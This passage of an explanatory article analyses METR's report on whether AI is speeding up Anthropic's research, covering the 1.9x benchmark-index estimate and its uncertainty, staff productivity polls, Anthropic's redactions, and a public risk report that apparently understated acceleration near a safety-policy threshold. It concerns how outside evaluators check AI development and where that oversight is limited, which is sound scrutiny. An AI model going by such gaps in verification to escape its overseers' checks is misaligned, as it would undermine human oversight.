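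The report is clearly authentic, since METR published it on its own website and an Anthropic co-founder responded the same day. It is harder to verify which models the scores belong to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Anthropic gave METR these codenames and uses different ones internally. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models, Brinsa notes, so it could not rerun a test to check the score Anthropic recorded for Model 4. If Anthropic had attached a score to the wrong checkpoint, METR's trend would contain the same mistake.

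METR also depended on Anthropic to tell it what evidence existed. It worked most closely with two employees who, it believed, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR got most of what it requested, but that doesn't show that it saw most of the relevant evidence, because it couldn't request data it didn't know existed.

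METR's conclusion is a little more credible because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration and changed its mind. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, and much of AI progress depends on adding computing power, so a company would need a remarkable increase in something else to double its pace. METR gives this reasoning in its opening pages, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German.

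### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The best-documented evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

**acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before**

METR estimated that the index now rises 1.9 times as fast as it used to, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's illustration of this, which is that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

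The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions that put easy and hard tasks on a single scale. Brinsa reports that when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

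The scale matters because a score has no natural unit of progress. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the tasks on a benchmark. In percentage points, progress slowed from 25 in the first year to 15 in the second. But the odds of success tripled each year, from 1 to 3 to 9, so progress was steady on that scale. If the last few tasks are far harder than the rest, progress may have sped up.

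A faster pace is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. In the invented example, the index rose 19 points in twelve months. It might now be rising by 19 points a year, or it might still be rising by 10 and have gained the other 9 all at once when an unusually good model arrived. In the following year it would gain 19 points in the first case and 10 in the second. The newest unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible.

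The choice of baseline could have inflated METR's estimate. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast. METR acknowledges this and says the estimate might also be too high because the index relies on tasks that are easy to verify. It says the estimate might instead be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

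Epoch AI's finding of acceleration, described earlier, doesn't confirm METR's, because the reasoning models behind Epoch's finding were being sold well before October 2025.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic may well have kept using much more computing power each year, but a steady rate of growth can't easily explain why progress sped up.

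METR was much less certain about what caused the increase. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

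The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, the increase equals the old pace, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes the present pace 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times what it would otherwise be. If AI caused only half of the increase, the multiple would be 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3.

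Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the company by as much.

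The formula that Redwood Research published in response to Anthropic's April survey gives a rough estimate of how staff speed affects overall progress. If staff worked 12 times as fast, overall progress would be nearly three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. The respondents may have overestimated the speedup, or the newest model may have arrived too recently to have much effect on the index.

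### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it, which is a broader right than the one Reuters described for METR's embedded team. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material.

METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and descriptions elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that METR considered important for its conclusions, although some are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers can therefore see where information was withheld, which they could not do with OpenAI's summer pilot.

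The public version includes the index results, the dates of the unreleased models, the staff polls and some remarks from interviews. Anthropic removed the detailed description of the data METR received, leaving a summarized list. According to thezvi, it also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. KSL says the redactions limited how METR could share more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

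Readers have no good reason to assume that the missing evidence points to a faster pace or to a slower one. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. In thezvi's reading, METR is implying that it has a stronger case than Anthropic let it publish, which goes further than METR does. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That rule would cover both a description of a successful training method, which would support METR's conclusion, and a description of an obstacle that competitors could learn to avoid, which might count against it.

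Redactions do the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous. If METR had found a log that plainly recorded a failed test, readers would only need to trust its honesty. Here they also have to trust its judgment on questions about which the people who had seen the evidence still disagreed. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Which conclusions a reader can check

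METR's conclusions need very different amounts of trust. The table sorts them by what an outsider can do with each one.

| Conclusion | Evidence the public has | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models have improved faster since October 2025 | The models themselves and public benchmarks | Rerun the tests |
| With unreleased models included, the pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one | Index results based on Anthropic's scores | Question the method, but take the scores on trust |
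| Staff feel about 12 times as productive | The average from informal polls | See that the method is weak, but take the average on trust |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | METR's statement that it is confident | Rely on METR's judgment |
| AI now accounts for most of the increase | A few interview remarks and METR's estimate | Rely on METR's judgment |
| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | METR's statement, without the analysis | Rely on METR's judgment |

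The first conclusion is the easiest to check but the least useful on its own because, as explained earlier, the released models are also consistent with a single jump.

The headline figure doesn't depend heavily on the redacted evidence, which readers must take on trust. The index results, which Anthropic did not redact, give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR settled on a similar range of roughly 1.3 to 3 after seeing all the evidence. The conclusions about causes and bottlenecks depend much more on the redacted evidence, and readers need those conclusions to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

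METR was least sure about bottlenecks. Its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its current view. A government whose plans assume that nothing will slow Anthropic down in the next twelve months would be relying on the weakest of these conclusions.

### The two versions of the August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, described in the first section. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. It did warn the public that it had become less sure that the speedup was below two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

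Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the measurement was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The difference matters because a doubling bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's account doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. Still, Anthropic could have said, without revealing its research methods, that its estimate was just below two and might be too low or too high. Protecting those methods therefore doesn't explain the omission.

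Anthropic gave more specific estimates in the autumn. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The figure in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's November figure does not prove that the August sentence was false. According to Benzinga, Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with how fast the same work would go without AI. METR's main figure compares Anthropic's pace in October with its own earlier pace. METR estimates that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, which would mean AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, still below two.

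But that calculation ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025. If AI had made Anthropic's progress 20 per cent faster in the earlier period, the multiple would be about 1.9. If the speed-up had been 30 per cent, it would be about 2.1. Nobody has measured the earlier contribution well enough to choose between these figures. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She may be right, but that depends on which comparison the policy calls for and how it treats AI's earlier help.

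### The dispute over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy as responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

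He is right that this evidence differs from most safety evidence. Publishing a transcript of a failed safety test may do little harm beyond embarrassing the company, but publishing a list of the training methods that brought the largest gains would help every competitor and, if rapid progress is dangerous, add to the danger.

His argument is much weaker for evidence that doesn't describe methods. A more detailed estimate of the acceleration would hardly help an engineer at another company decide what to try next. Readers also can't tell which redactions he would defend on safety grounds and which only on commercial ones. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so it had considerable commercial interests.

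Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of what AI companies claim about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague for anyone to verify. She said outside investigators should therefore produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgments.

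Cotra expects several benefits from this. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to copy them, because they learn about competitors' work mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

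METR's report shows why she is right about judging evaluators. METR concedes that it did not achieve the transparency she describes. Outsiders can't tell whether the team weighed the redacted evidence well, or whether the members who disagreed with the majority had the better argument. METR's good record is a reason to believe the report, but a careless evaluator could publish one with the same conclusions and gaps.

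Cotra's point about competitors weakens her argument in this case, because if they learn mainly from public documents, they could learn how to speed up their research from the same documents they use to learn how to monitor their models. But she was writing about the risk of losing control and how companies manage it, and she accepted that investigators would have to redact some intellectual property. She was not asking Anthropic to publish its training methods, so she and McCandlish disagree less than it might appear.

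Anthropic could have addressed more of her concerns without publishing its methods. It could have released growth rates but not the techniques behind them, or let a second assessor read the full report and say whether they reached the same conclusions. It could still publish a hash of the 100-page report now and release the report itself in a few years, when its methods will probably be out of date. A faster option would be for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which the writer Kelsey Piper suggested and thezvi endorses.

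### What would allow a further check

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. If that analysis agrees with METR's, that should add little to readers' confidence, since both draw on Anthropic's records and perhaps on the work of the same two researchers. Readers would learn more from a different figure, or from a calculation of AI's share that they could follow. They could also compare Anthropic's analysis with METR's table of redactions. If the company publishes something it had made METR remove, either the need for secrecy has passed or it was smaller than Anthropic claimed.

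Data from OpenAI on its own models over time could help explain what happened at Anthropic, but couldn't confirm it. If OpenAI's models also began to improve faster in late 2025, a cause common to both companies, such as AI assistance, would become more likely than one specific to Anthropic, such as its hiring. The OpenAI figures that Naam cited, described in an earlier section, can't settle this because they measure the length of tasks in OpenAI's own work, which can't be compared directly with an index of benchmark scores.

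The best check will be how the models perform once they are public. If Anthropic releases Model 4 and says which product it became, anyone can run public benchmarks on it and see whether it is as capable as the scores Anthropic gave METR imply. Later models will help show whether the pace of progress changed. In the invented example, the index would rise by another 19 points by October 2027 if the pace had changed, and by only 10 if the past year was a single jump.
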